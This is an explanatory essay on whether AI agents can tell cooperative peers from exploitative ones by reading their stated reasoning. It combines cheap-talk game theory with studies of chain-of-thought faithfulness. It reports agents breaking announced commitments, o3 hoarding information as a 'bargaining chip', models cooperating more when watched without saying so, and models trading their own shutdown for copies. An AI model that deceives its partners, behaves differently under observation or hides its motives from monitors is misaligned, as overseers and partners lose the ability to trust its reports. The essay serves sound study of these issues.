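# Whether AI agents can tell cooperative peers from exploitative ones by reading their stated reasoning

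## What is being asked, and when words can reveal intent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, and an LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it act, for example by placing an order, reserving a machine or sending a message. Developers increasingly run several agents in a shared setting, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. Agents can write out their reasons for acting, and other agents can read them. The question is whether an agent can use this text to tell peers that intend to cooperate from peers that intend to exploit it.

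Cooperative intent here means a plan to take the action that benefits the partner or the group, at least if the partner does the same. An exploiter is an agent that plans to gain by not cooperating while its partner cooperates. In both definitions, a plan counts if it guides what the agent does, whether or not the agent has wishes or experiences like a person's.

Suppose two agents share a pool of server time, and the machines become very slow when both take as much as they could use. On Monday each takes a modest share. One agent plans to keep doing so for as long as its partner does. The other has a large job due on Friday and plans to use most of the pool that day, expecting that a week of restraint will lead its partner to leave it free. Monday's usage log has identical entries for both agents, so we can't use it to tell the two plans apart, because they differ only in what happens on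 Friday.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026) point out in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* that the same trade can be a hedge or a speculation, and that a counterparty that cannot tell which may react defensively even when the two sides' aims partly agree. *SODE* (2026), a framework for evaluating LLM agents in social situations, starts from the similar observation that two agents can earn identical scores even though one complies passively, which invites exploitation, and the other exploits.

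The problem remains when agents can signal. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulate simple programmed agents (not language models) that can send a cooperative signal or stay silent, and then cooperate or defect depending on whether the partner signalled. Of the eight possible strategies, one signals and then cooperates only with partners that also signalled. This is a conditional cooperator, meaning an agent that cooperates if it expects its partner to. Another signals and then always defects. Both signal, and both defect when the partner is silent. Their actions differ only when the partner signals, and by the time the difference shows, the partner may already have cooperated and lost by it.

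### What a peer might read

Agents exchange several kinds of text, which differ in who writes them, who they are written for, and what a reader can check.

A chain of thought is the text a model generates before its answer. Other agents usually cannot see it, but researchers often can. In *CoopEval* (2026), six LLM agents, including ones built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play social dilemmas, games where each player gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates. A judge model then checks each agent's chain of thought for any of 15 predefined justifications. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a similar list of 17, including maximising everyone's combined payoff, conforming to social norms, and assessing whether the other player can be trusted. Researchers can use these counts to see which reasons appear in private text, but not to learn what a peer could infer,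 since the peer never reads that text.

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often show users a summary instead of the chain of thought, which is itself an account of the model's reasoning. A peer that receives the summary may miss a detail that would have revealed a plan, even if nobody meant to leave it out.

A rationale is a short explanation that an agent writes for others to read. An announcement is a public statement of the action the agent will take. Readers can later check an announcement against the action, but they cannot check a rationale this way because the log does not record the agent's actual reasons. An agent that cooperated and wrote "because this is fair" may have cooperated for another reason.

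Finally, an agent may publish its strategy as program code or as written instructions that it then carries out. If the published text is what actually runs, the reader can read the plan itself instead of inferring it from a description.

"Stated reasoning" here means any text in which an agent gives reasons for its action, whether or not those reasons produced the action. A chain of thought seems the most likely kind to reveal the truth, because the agent did not write it for an audience. That advantage may disappear once chains of thought are shared. If a sender (the agent that writes) has reason to expect that a receiver (the agent that reads and then acts) will see its chain of thought, it has the same incentive to shape that text as to shape a rationale.

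### Faithfulness and honesty

A peer can be misled about an agent's decision if the agent's written reasoning is unfaithful or its reporting is dishonest, and either can happen without the other. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the decision. Honest reporting means telling others the plan and reasons one holds privately.

An agent's private reasoning can be faithful, meaning that it drives the agent's choice, even when the agent is dishonest with its partner. Suppose an agent reasons in its chain of thought that "my partner will cooperate, so defecting earns me more", and defects for that reason, but tells its partner that it will cooperate because both of them do better that way.

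An agent can honestly report private reasoning that is itself unfaithful. For example, its chain of thought might argue for cooperating on grounds of fairness, and it might repeat that argument to its partner word for word, when it actually chose cooperation because the prompt listed that option first. The partner would then believe it had met a fair-minded agent, even though the agent would have defected if the order had been reversed.

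A receiver that reads only public text needs that text to report the agent's private reasoning honestly, and needs the reasoning to reflect the agent's decision faithfully. A researcher who reads the chain of thought doesn't depend on the public text being honest, but still depends on the reasoning being faithful. The distinction also affects remedies, because penalties for lying don't correct an agent whose private reasoning misdescribes its own decision.

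To report its plan dishonestly, an agent needs somewhere private to keep a plan that differs from its message. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier work by Poje and colleagues on private deliberation in games as showing that separating private reasoning from public communication can create the conditions for deception. Dishonest reporting is different from commitment breaking, which means taking an action other than the one announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, departed from announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios on average. However, the researchers had assigned those announcements, and most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. A mismatch between announcement and action therefore doesn't establish that the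 agent held one plan and reported another.

### When knowing a partner's intent helps

Even if the text is faithful and honest and the receiver reads it perfectly, it may not lead to cooperation. That depends on the game, as two examples show. Both games are symmetric, so the entries below give only one player's payoffs.

| Game and own action | Partner cooperates | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
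| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt: hunt stag (cooperate) | 9 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: hunt rabbits | 8 | 7 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025) defines the game by the order of its payoffs. A player gets the most for defecting against a cooperator, less for mutual cooperation, less again for mutual defection, and the least for cooperating with a defector. Here those payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

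Let p be the probability the receiver assigns to its partner cooperating. Cooperating earns the receiver 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting therefore earns 1 + p more. This advantage rises from 1 when the receiver is sure its partner will defect to 2 when it is sure its partner will cooperate, since it then gets 5 instead of 3. Evidence that a partner intends to cooperate therefore makes defection more attractive. A self-interested agent that could read cooperative intent perfectly, and played each partner only once, would exploit every cooperator it met.

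The ability becomes useful to an exploiter when players can refuse to play, because it can then read rationales to choose whom to exploit. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an optional prisoner's dilemma in which walking away earns something between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If walking away earns 2, a self-interested agent that intends to defect should enter the game when 1 + 4p exceeds 2, where p is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating. This holds when p is above 25%.

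Accurately inferring a partner's intent supports cooperation only when an agent's best response depends on what the partner does. This can result from the agent's own preferences, repeated play, or the game's payoffs.

A conditional cooperator may dislike exploiting a partner that cooperated. If that dislike is worth 3 points, its payoff for defecting on a cooperator falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, and it will cooperate whenever p is at least 0.5. Farrell and Rabin (1996) remark in *Cheap Talk* that people in experiments with moderate stakes tend to behave as if they wanted to cooperate when the other player does, and not otherwise. Whether LLM agents behave this way is an empirical question, since it can't be inferred from the payoff table they are given.

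Repetition can sustain cooperation because a player who defects risks losing future gains. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to John Nash's comments on the first experiments with the game. Suppose both players follow a rule of permanent retaliation, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. *Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, works out the condition on δ that sustains cooperation under this rule, using these same payoffs.

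Cooperating in every round earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which sums to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5, which means at least an even chance of meeting again. The minimum δ rises with the temptation to defect. If defecting on a cooperator earned 10 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 7/9.

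That calculation assumes the partner follows the retaliation rule, but a receiver that has only read a rationale can't be sure of this. Suppose the partner follows the rule with probability p and otherwise always defects, and let δ be 0.75. Over the whole game, two rule-followers earn 12 each. A permanent defector earns 8 against a rule-follower, which earns 3, and two permanent defectors earn 4 each. Following the rule then pays when 12p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 8p + 4(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.2. At δ = 0.5 the receiver would have to be certain that the partner follows the rule. The longer the game is expected to last, the less confidence in the partner the receiver needs to risk the first cooperative move.

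The remaining possibility is that the game was never a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays more than defecting on a cooperator, while cooperating alone is still the worst outcome. In the Rousseau story that gives the game its name, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave and catch smaller game alone. A hunter should hunt stag if certain that the other will, and smaller game if certain that the other won't, so an accurate reading of the partner is enough to decide. The repeated game above, with totals of 12, 8, 4 and 3, has the same structure, and so does the prisoner's dilemma as the conditional cooperator values it. Most of what follows about the stag hunt therefore applies to them too.

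### Cheap talk

Economists have long asked whether a receiver should believe what it reads about its partner's plan. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of how informed parties communicate follow one of two approaches. In the first, which began with work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because listeners can verify what they hear. In the second, speakers can say anything, and their messages are costless, non-binding and impossible to check. Economists call such messages cheap talk. An ordinary rationale or announcement from an LLM agent is cheap talk, at least in a single encounter. A published strategy that runs as written is closer to the verifiable disclosure of the first approach.

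Cheap talk can still carry information. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, that must place her in a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, she has no reason to misstate her ability and Rayco has no reason to doubt her. If she wants the demanding job regardless because it pays better, she will say she is able either way, so her statement conveys no information about her ability.

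Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case between these extremes. A sender knows a quantity that the receiver does not, and wants the receiver to overestimate it somewhat. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone) the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in part of the proof and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

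Vagueness can make Sally's reports credible. Suppose her ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she wants Rayco to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is. Precise reports would fail because she would inflate every one. But suppose she can say only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3), and Rayco responds with the average belief for each, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is 0.2, she wants Rayco to believe 0.3. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "low", because "high" would exaggerate more than she wants. If she wanted to inflate by 0.25 or more, no division of this kind would work, and Rayco could learn nothing from what she says. Crawford and Sobel's general result is that communication can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are.

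Farrell and Rabin caution that every game of this type has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker, knowing this, sends messages unrelated to the truth. They regard this equilibrium as absurd when the two share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them believed. LLM agents share a rich language, so their main obstacle is probably judging each other's motives rather than understanding each other's words.

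Statements about plans differ from statements about facts because hearing them may change what the listener does, which may in turn change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once the listener believes it. For example, "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when said to a friend the speaker wants to eat with.

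The message "I will cooperate" fails both conditions in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The speaker wants the partner to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do, and it gains by defecting even if the partner believes the message.

The stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0 is harder. Robert Aumann used it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) to attack the idea that talk leads to cooperation. In this game, "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a speaker who expects the partner to hunt stag earns 9 by doing the same and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signaling, because a speaker who has decided to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, earning 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner hunts rabbits. Both kinds of speaker send the same message, so Aumann concluded that a listener learns nothing from it about what the speaker will do.

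The same holds for promises about a whole series of rounds. In Farrell and Rabin's example, one of two competing firms proposes that both restrict output, with each returning to normal production if the other cheats. Even a proposer that intended to cheat would want its rival to accept, because it would profit from the rival's restraint until the rival found out. The permanent defector in the repeated prisoner's dilemma above gains in the same way, scoring 8 against a rule-follower compared with 4 against another defector.

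Economists disagreed about how far Aumann's argument reaches. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Joseph Farrell thought a self-committing statement about one's plans should be believed, while Aumann thought it must also be self-signaling. Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling when the speaker chooses an action before choosing what to say. But he thought a speaker that talks first and decides afterwards may well persuade itself to hunt stag.

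Experiments with people partly support both sides. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 subjects in Manchester play either a game like Aumann's or a variant in which a player who chooses the safe action earns the same whatever the partner does. Both players announced their intentions at the same time. Those who announced the cooperative action took it 87% of the time in the variant but 45% of the time in the game like Aumann's, where slightly different payoffs gave them a motive to mislead.

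Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, got a very different result in Barcelona with one-way messages on slips of paper. Across three versions of the stag hunt, one of them with Aumann's payoffs, senders who wrote that they would cooperate did so 94% of the time. Without messages, players cooperated only 35% of the time. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, and everyone knew this, a cooperative message led to cooperative play only a little over half the time, and results varied greatly between groups. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of messages, most senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did.

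The two studies differ in who spoke, whether they used paper or a screen, and which students took part, and Charness could not say which difference explains the gap. I think the effect of deciding before or after speaking is the result to apply to LLM agents, with some caution. An agent that works out its move in a private chain of thought and then writes a message to its peers has decided before speaking, and people's cooperative messages were least reliable in that order.

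### How many false messages a receiver can tolerate

Aumann's conclusion is all or nothing, but in practice a receiver faces a mix of truthful and untruthful senders. The stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0 shows what share of senders must be truthful for the receiver to rely on their messages.

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns the receiver 9p and hunting rabbits earns 8p + 7(1 − p). Hunting stag is at least as good when p ≥ 7(1 − p), which means p ≥ 7/8, or 0.875. The threshold is high because a lone stag hunter loses 7 compared with hunting rabbits, while a successful one gains only 1.

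Suppose that half of all senders will hunt stag, and that 90% of these send the message "I will hunt stag". Let f be the share of the other senders, those who will hunt rabbits, that send it too. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sender of the message will cooperate is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + f).

| Non-cooperators who send the message (f) | Probability that the sender cooperates | Receiver's average payoff, stag | Receiver's average payoff, rabbits |
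|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 8.10 | 7.90 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 4.50 | 7.50 |

At 10% the receiver should believe the message and cooperate. At 30% the message is still informative, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75, but the receiver should still hunt rabbits. At 90% both kinds of sender write the message equally often, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Setting 0.9 / (0.9 + f) equal to 0.875 gives the highest tolerable rate, f = 0.9/7, or about 13%. Cooperators must therefore send the message at least seven times as often as non-cooperators do. In the version of Charness's experiment with these payoffs, senders followed through on 79 of 89 cooperative messages, or 89%, slightly above the 87.5% that a receiver needs.

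The highest false-message rate a receiver can tolerate rises with the share of cooperators among senders. If 70% of senders are cooperators, the receiver can tolerate a rate of 30%; if only 30% are, the rate must stay below about 5.5%. An agent may therefore be right to trust a rationale in one marketplace but not in another.

With longer texts, such as a page of reasoning, f covers more than lying. The receiver may mistake a non-cooperator for a cooperator because the sender lied, because the sender's stated reasoning was unfaithful, or because the receiver misread the text. The 13% limit applies to all these errors combined. A receiver that recognises 90% of cooperators and wrongly accepts 20% of non-cooperators would do much better than chance, but would still lose, on average, by acting on its judgement in this game.

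Nothing in the game keeps f low. A sender that has settled on rabbits earns 1 more whenever its message persuades the receiver, and sending the message carries no penalty, so all such senders have reason to send it. If they all do, the receiver stops listening. The cooperators then lose the most, because they can no longer identify themselves. At f = 10%, a sender committed to hunting stag earns 8.1 on average, because 90% of the time it sends a message that the receiver acts on. Without messages, the receiver plays safe and that sender earns nothing. Messages raise the receiver's average only from 7.5 to 7.6.

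Something outside the payoff table has to deter lying. In this stag hunt, any deterrent worth more than 1 point would be enough. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who deceives a conditional cooperator gets 5 points instead of 1, so the deterrent would have to be worth more than 4. It can be external, as when Bańka and Chudziak let a receiver audit some of a sender's claims and penalise false ones. It can also be the sender's own reluctance to lie. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than game theory suggests they should, and a model trained to be honest might be similarly reluctant, though the receiver would need to know how strong that reluctance is when lying would gain 4 points.

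## Whether an agent's written reasoning matches its decision

An agent's written reasoning is easiest to judge when the reader sees all of it and the agent had no audience to mislead. Researchers come close to this when they have agents play games and write down reasons that no other player reads. A peer usually sees less, so it will probably miss whatever the researchers fail to find in the text.

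### How the reasoning of cooperators and defectors differs

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a public goods game with groups of seven agents, all running on the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally among its members. With all seven agents in one pool, an agent lost about 0.77 tokens for each one it contributed, while the group gained 0.6. Agents also chose each round whether to join a pool whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Without such sanctions, an agent always earned more by free-riding, which means keeping its own tokens and taking a share of everyone else's.

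The prompts asked for a written reason with every decision. Agents could not send messages or read one another's reasons.

The experiments ran from January to March 2025. Groups running on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B reached and sustained high contributions. In groups running on o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributions collapsed. The cooperative models cited fostering cooperation in 91.5% of the reasons they gave for their contributions, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. They described benefiting from others' contributions without reciprocating in 0.1% of their reasons, compared with 28.3% for o1-mini.

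These percentages come from labels that GPT-4o assigned to the agents' rationales. It received one rationale at a time, with definitions of 15 kinds of justification, such as fostering cooperation, avoiding retaliation and maximising payoff. It could assign several labels or none, and it returned them with an explanation and a confidence score. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention manual validation but report no rate of agreement with human readers in their account of the method. They rely on earlier work in which models and people labelled text similarly. Even perfect agreement would show only that the labels fit the rationales, which might still misdescribe the decisions.

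Suppose a receiver reads one rationale from an agent that is equally likely to come from the cooperative groups or the o1-mini groups. If the rationale contains a cooperative argument, the probability that the agent is from a cooperative group is 91.5 / (91.5 + 28.1), or about 77%. That is well above 50% but below the 87.5% required in the previous section's stag hunt.

An admission of free-riding is much stronger evidence, because the cooperative models almost never wrote one. The absence of an admission is weak evidence, since about 72% of o1-mini's rationales contained none. If a receiver starts with a 50% probability that an agent is from an o1-mini group, reading a rationale without an admission should lower that only to about 42%. The o1-mini agents contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of cases. Even if every admission came with one of these low contributions, about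 six in ten low contributions had no admission.

General talk of self-interest is a poor guide to whether an agent will contribute. The judge found payoff maximisation in 84.5% of the cooperative models' reasons for contributing. For example, one Llama agent gave all 20 tokens and explained that a bigger pool would raise its own payoff too.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the defecting group consists of a single model, o1-mini. Some of the difference may come from o1-mini's writing style, and a receiver that already knows which model its partner runs on may learn little more from the rationale. A better test would compare o1-mini's reasons when it contributed nothing with its reasons when it contributed generously, as it did in 24% of cases.

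In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to defect. Ten agents running on the same model held different pieces of information, and each needed four pieces to complete a task. Agents lost nothing by sending a piece and kept their own copy, and the prompt told them all to maximise the whole system's revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and submitting every finished task. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 17%.

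Agents wrote private thoughts before acting in each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, keeping leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent planned to use a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and agents had nothing to gain by bargaining.

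A second experiment tested whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate. When software answered every request automatically, o3 completed 95% of the maximum number of tasks, so it was able to do the work. When software sent all the requests and the agents had to decide whether to answer them, o3 completed 15% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. In the original game, a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output. These results are consistent with o3's written thoughts, which suggested that it treated information as something to trade.

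However, o3-mini did almost as badly as o3 when software sent the requests, completing 17% of the maximum, even though only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the withholding phrases. A reader looking for those phrases would have grouped it with the best cooperators. Bad execution may explain part of o3-mini's poor result, because it answered about three-quarters of requests truthfully but failed to submit about four in ten tasks that it had the pieces to complete. The thoughts and the task results may also come from different runs, since the table of coded thoughts lists 27 tasks per run for o3-mini and the main results list 103.

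The search used fixed word patterns instead of a judge. This makes the count easy to reproduce, but the search misses agents that describe withholding in other words and can pick up innocent uses of "leverage". The method description includes no comparison with human readers.

Written reasoning can help a reader predict an agent's behaviour without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what drives the agent's decisions. If a model usually writes about leverage before it withholds information, a reader can use that pattern whether or not those thoughts caused the withholding. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers need separate evidence for faithfulness and monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a behaviour from the text. A peer could rely on monitorable text as long as the pattern holds,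 but if the text is unfaithful, the pattern is more likely to break when the stakes or the partner change.

### Whether a change in behaviour appears in the text

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change something that affects an agent's behaviour and then check whether the agent's reasoning mentions it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) did this with GLM 5.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its main aim was to find out whether agents help a partner because they give weight to its welfare or because they expect something in return.

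In the simulated environment, each agent earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits per round for upkeep. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The agent chooses between two packages of work, each of which assigns tasks and credits to both the agent and another model. In some choices, more credits for the agent mean fewer for the other model. In others, the agent must choose between keeping one model running and giving the other more credits, or can take on work it likes less so that the other model gets work that model prefers.

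Perrault and Wilder described the other model in seven ways. Two descriptions called it the agent's own "continuation" or "fork", which the prompts defined as having the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and the same text in view. Four others gave it a different history, different weights, similar goals or similar capabilities. In the last, it came from an unknown family and had mostly spent its spare resources playing video games.

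They also varied the setting. In the baseline, the other model would never learn what the agent chose. In the public setting, future partners could see all choices. In a third setting, the prompt described a repeated training evaluation that rewarded each model for its average number of credits. If cooperation rises when choices become public while the partner's description stays the same, the likely cause is the prospect of a better reputation or later help.

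GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as much as its own when that model was its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals, and less otherwise. It often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a "continuation", but almost never for a "fork", although the prompts differed only in that label. When choices became public, it gave more weight to its partners' credits and gave up more of its preferred tasks. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. In the repeated evaluation, both models became less cooperative.

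Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every partner in the baseline, and making choices public had little effect on it. It was more likely to allow the shutdown of the partner that played video games. In the repeated evaluation, it began to favour its own copies over other models.

Perrault and Wilder then asked how much of these changes a reader could have found in the text, using two comparisons. In the comparison of public choices with the baseline, a judge model looked for mentions of reputation or reciprocity as a reason to cooperate. In the comparison of the video-game player with a neutral partner, it looked for disapproval of how the partner used its resources. The judge read the full chain of thought for GLM 5.3 and whatever summary the provider returned for the other two models. It also read a short reason that the prompt asked each model to give after its choice.

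The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three models under study. The researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with it on 90%. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

To connect the labels to behaviour, Perrault and Wilder split each change in cooperation, Δ, into contributions from responses with and without the relevant reason:

Δ = Σₖ E[1{label = k} × (Y − m₀(X))]

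Y is 1 if the agent cooperated in its response and 0 if it did not. The term m₀(X) is the rate of cooperation in the comparison condition for the same kind of choice, and the sum runs over the labels k. For each label, the calculation counts how many more responses were cooperative than the comparison rate would predict.

Suppose a model cooperates in 40 of 100 baseline responses and 60 of 100 public ones, and that 30 of the 100 public responses mention reputation.

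| Public responses | Number | Cooperated | Expected at the baseline rate | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention reputation | 30 | 27 | 12 | 15 points |
| Do not mention it | 70 | 33 | 28 | 5 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 points |

Responses that mention reputation account for 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the rise. If only 10 responses had mentioned it and 9 of those had cooperated, they would have accounted for 5 points, or 25%. The share exceeds 100% when responses that don't mention reputation cooperate less often than in the baseline.

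In most comparisons, most of GLM 5.3's change in behaviour came from responses that stated the relevant reason. In one exception, GLM treated the video-game player noticeably differently when deciding whether to give up preferred tasks, but its chain of thought did not clearly attribute this to how that partner spent its resources. GPT-5.6 Sol's text understated several changes in behaviour and left some out almost entirely. Claude Fable 5.1's text was more informative in most comparisons but also did not reflect some changes.

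Leaving reputation out of the reasoning is stronger evidence of a mismatch than mentioning it is of a match. If making choices public raises cooperation, and the extra cooperation comes from responses that never mention reputation, then the written reasoning omits something that affected the decision. When responses do mention reputation, it may still be a convenient justification, since the model can read in the prompt that others will see its choice. For example, a model might cooperate 40 times out of 100 whether or not its choices are public, and cite reputation each time it cooperates in public. The calculation would then attribute a 24-point rise in cooperation to the responses that mention reputation and a 24-point fall to the rest, even though reputation had changed nothing.

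GPT-5.6 Sol cooperates more when its choices are public. If its summary leaves this out, a partner could wrongly expect it to cooperate just as much in private, even if everything in the summary is true. The partner might discover the mistake only in a transaction that nobody else can see.

### From reasons to a conclusion, and from the conclusion to an action

An agent's action can fail to match its written reasoning because its conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons, or because it doesn't act on its conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two failures separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker. Poker has no cooperative action, but it lets researchers compare each decision with a numerical rule. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

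Wang first measured how often agents acted against their own conclusions, identifying those conclusions in two ways. In the first, a program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. By this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its conclusion in 26.4% of decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 22.0%. When the conclusion was instead read from a line where the prompt had told the agent to state its decision, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

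Most of the apparent inconsistency arose because the program misread the agents' reasoning. An agent that writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and a program that takes the last recognisable phrase will often choose the wrong one. The program also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. DeepSeek-Reasoner kept its reasoning in a separate field, so only the explicit line was usable. It acted against that line in 1.4% of cases, though only 62% of its responses contained one.

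The low figures warrant some caution too, because the agents wrote the decision line just before the action and could easily repeat the same word. The figures also may not apply to announcements addressed to other players, like those in the study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues.

The step from reasons to conclusion was less reliable. Wang asked agents to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which calling a bet breaks even), a rule for choosing between actions, and their decision. In one response, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. It restated a rule to raise whenever its chance of winning exceeded the pot odds by more than 5 percentage points. It then decided to call, citing its hand's "marginal strength".

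About a third of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could trace were departures from the rule like this one. The others came from poor estimates or close decisions. Departures made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's traceable errors. Nearly all of Haiku's departures (99.5%) were toward caution. If Haiku had simply been bad at comparing numbers, its mistakes would have gone both ways. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, departures fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

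In a stag hunt, an agent with a similar habit might write that it will hunt stag if its partner is at least 87.5% likely to do so, estimate that likelihood at 95%, and still hunt rabbits because the partner "seems uncertain". A receiver that had read only the rule and the estimate would wrongly expect cooperation. No one has shown that the habit carries over from poker, but Wang suggests that agents given a stated disposition, such as being cooperative, might describe it accurately and still drift towards a cautious default.

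### Tests on single models

Many tests of faithfulness use a single model with no partner. A common design adds a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models in 41,832 runs with six kinds of hint. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. The models mentioned social pressure least often, at 35.5% for pressure to be consistent and 53.9% for pressure to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) likewise reports that faithfulness depends on how a preference reaches the model. Agents that deal with each other often face such pressures, for instance when a partner states a preference or refers to an earlier agreement, so their written reasoning may omit the influences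 that matter most between peers.

Other experiments vary how much the model reasons. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game with different numbers of written reasoning steps. It cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also reduced cooperation, by 57.7%. Written reasoning can therefore affect the decision it accompanies, so a receiver that asks for reasons before its partner acts may change the plan it is trying to learn about. The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without extended reasoning and in 96 of 100 with it.

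All these results concern particular models, and the reasoning of newer ones may be harder to read. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is harder to monitor.

### Full reasoning, summaries and rationales as evidence for a peer

The results for GLM 5.3 suggest that full reasoning gives a peer the most information, but it is also easy to misread. A careful cooperator may work out what it would gain by defecting before deciding not to. A receiver that searches for exploitative language could mistake this for a plan, much as Wang's program mistook options for conclusions. In the stag hunt, a receiver that wrongly rejects cooperators loses partners and can tolerate fewer false messages.

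A peer that sees only a summary of an agent's reasoning should give little weight to the absence of a motive. The provider may have left the motive out, or the model may never have written it down. Perrault and Wilder could not separate these explanations because they read full reasoning from one model and summaries from others. GLM 5.3 may write out its reasons more explicitly than GPT-5.6 Sol does. A provider could settle the question by applying the same coding to one model's full reasoning and to its summaries.

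A rationale is the text a peer is most likely to receive. When the agent writes it after choosing, as in Perrault and Wilder's prompts, it can't have influenced the choice and may have been invented to justify it. The judge read each closed model's rationale along with its summary, but some changes in behaviour appeared in neither.

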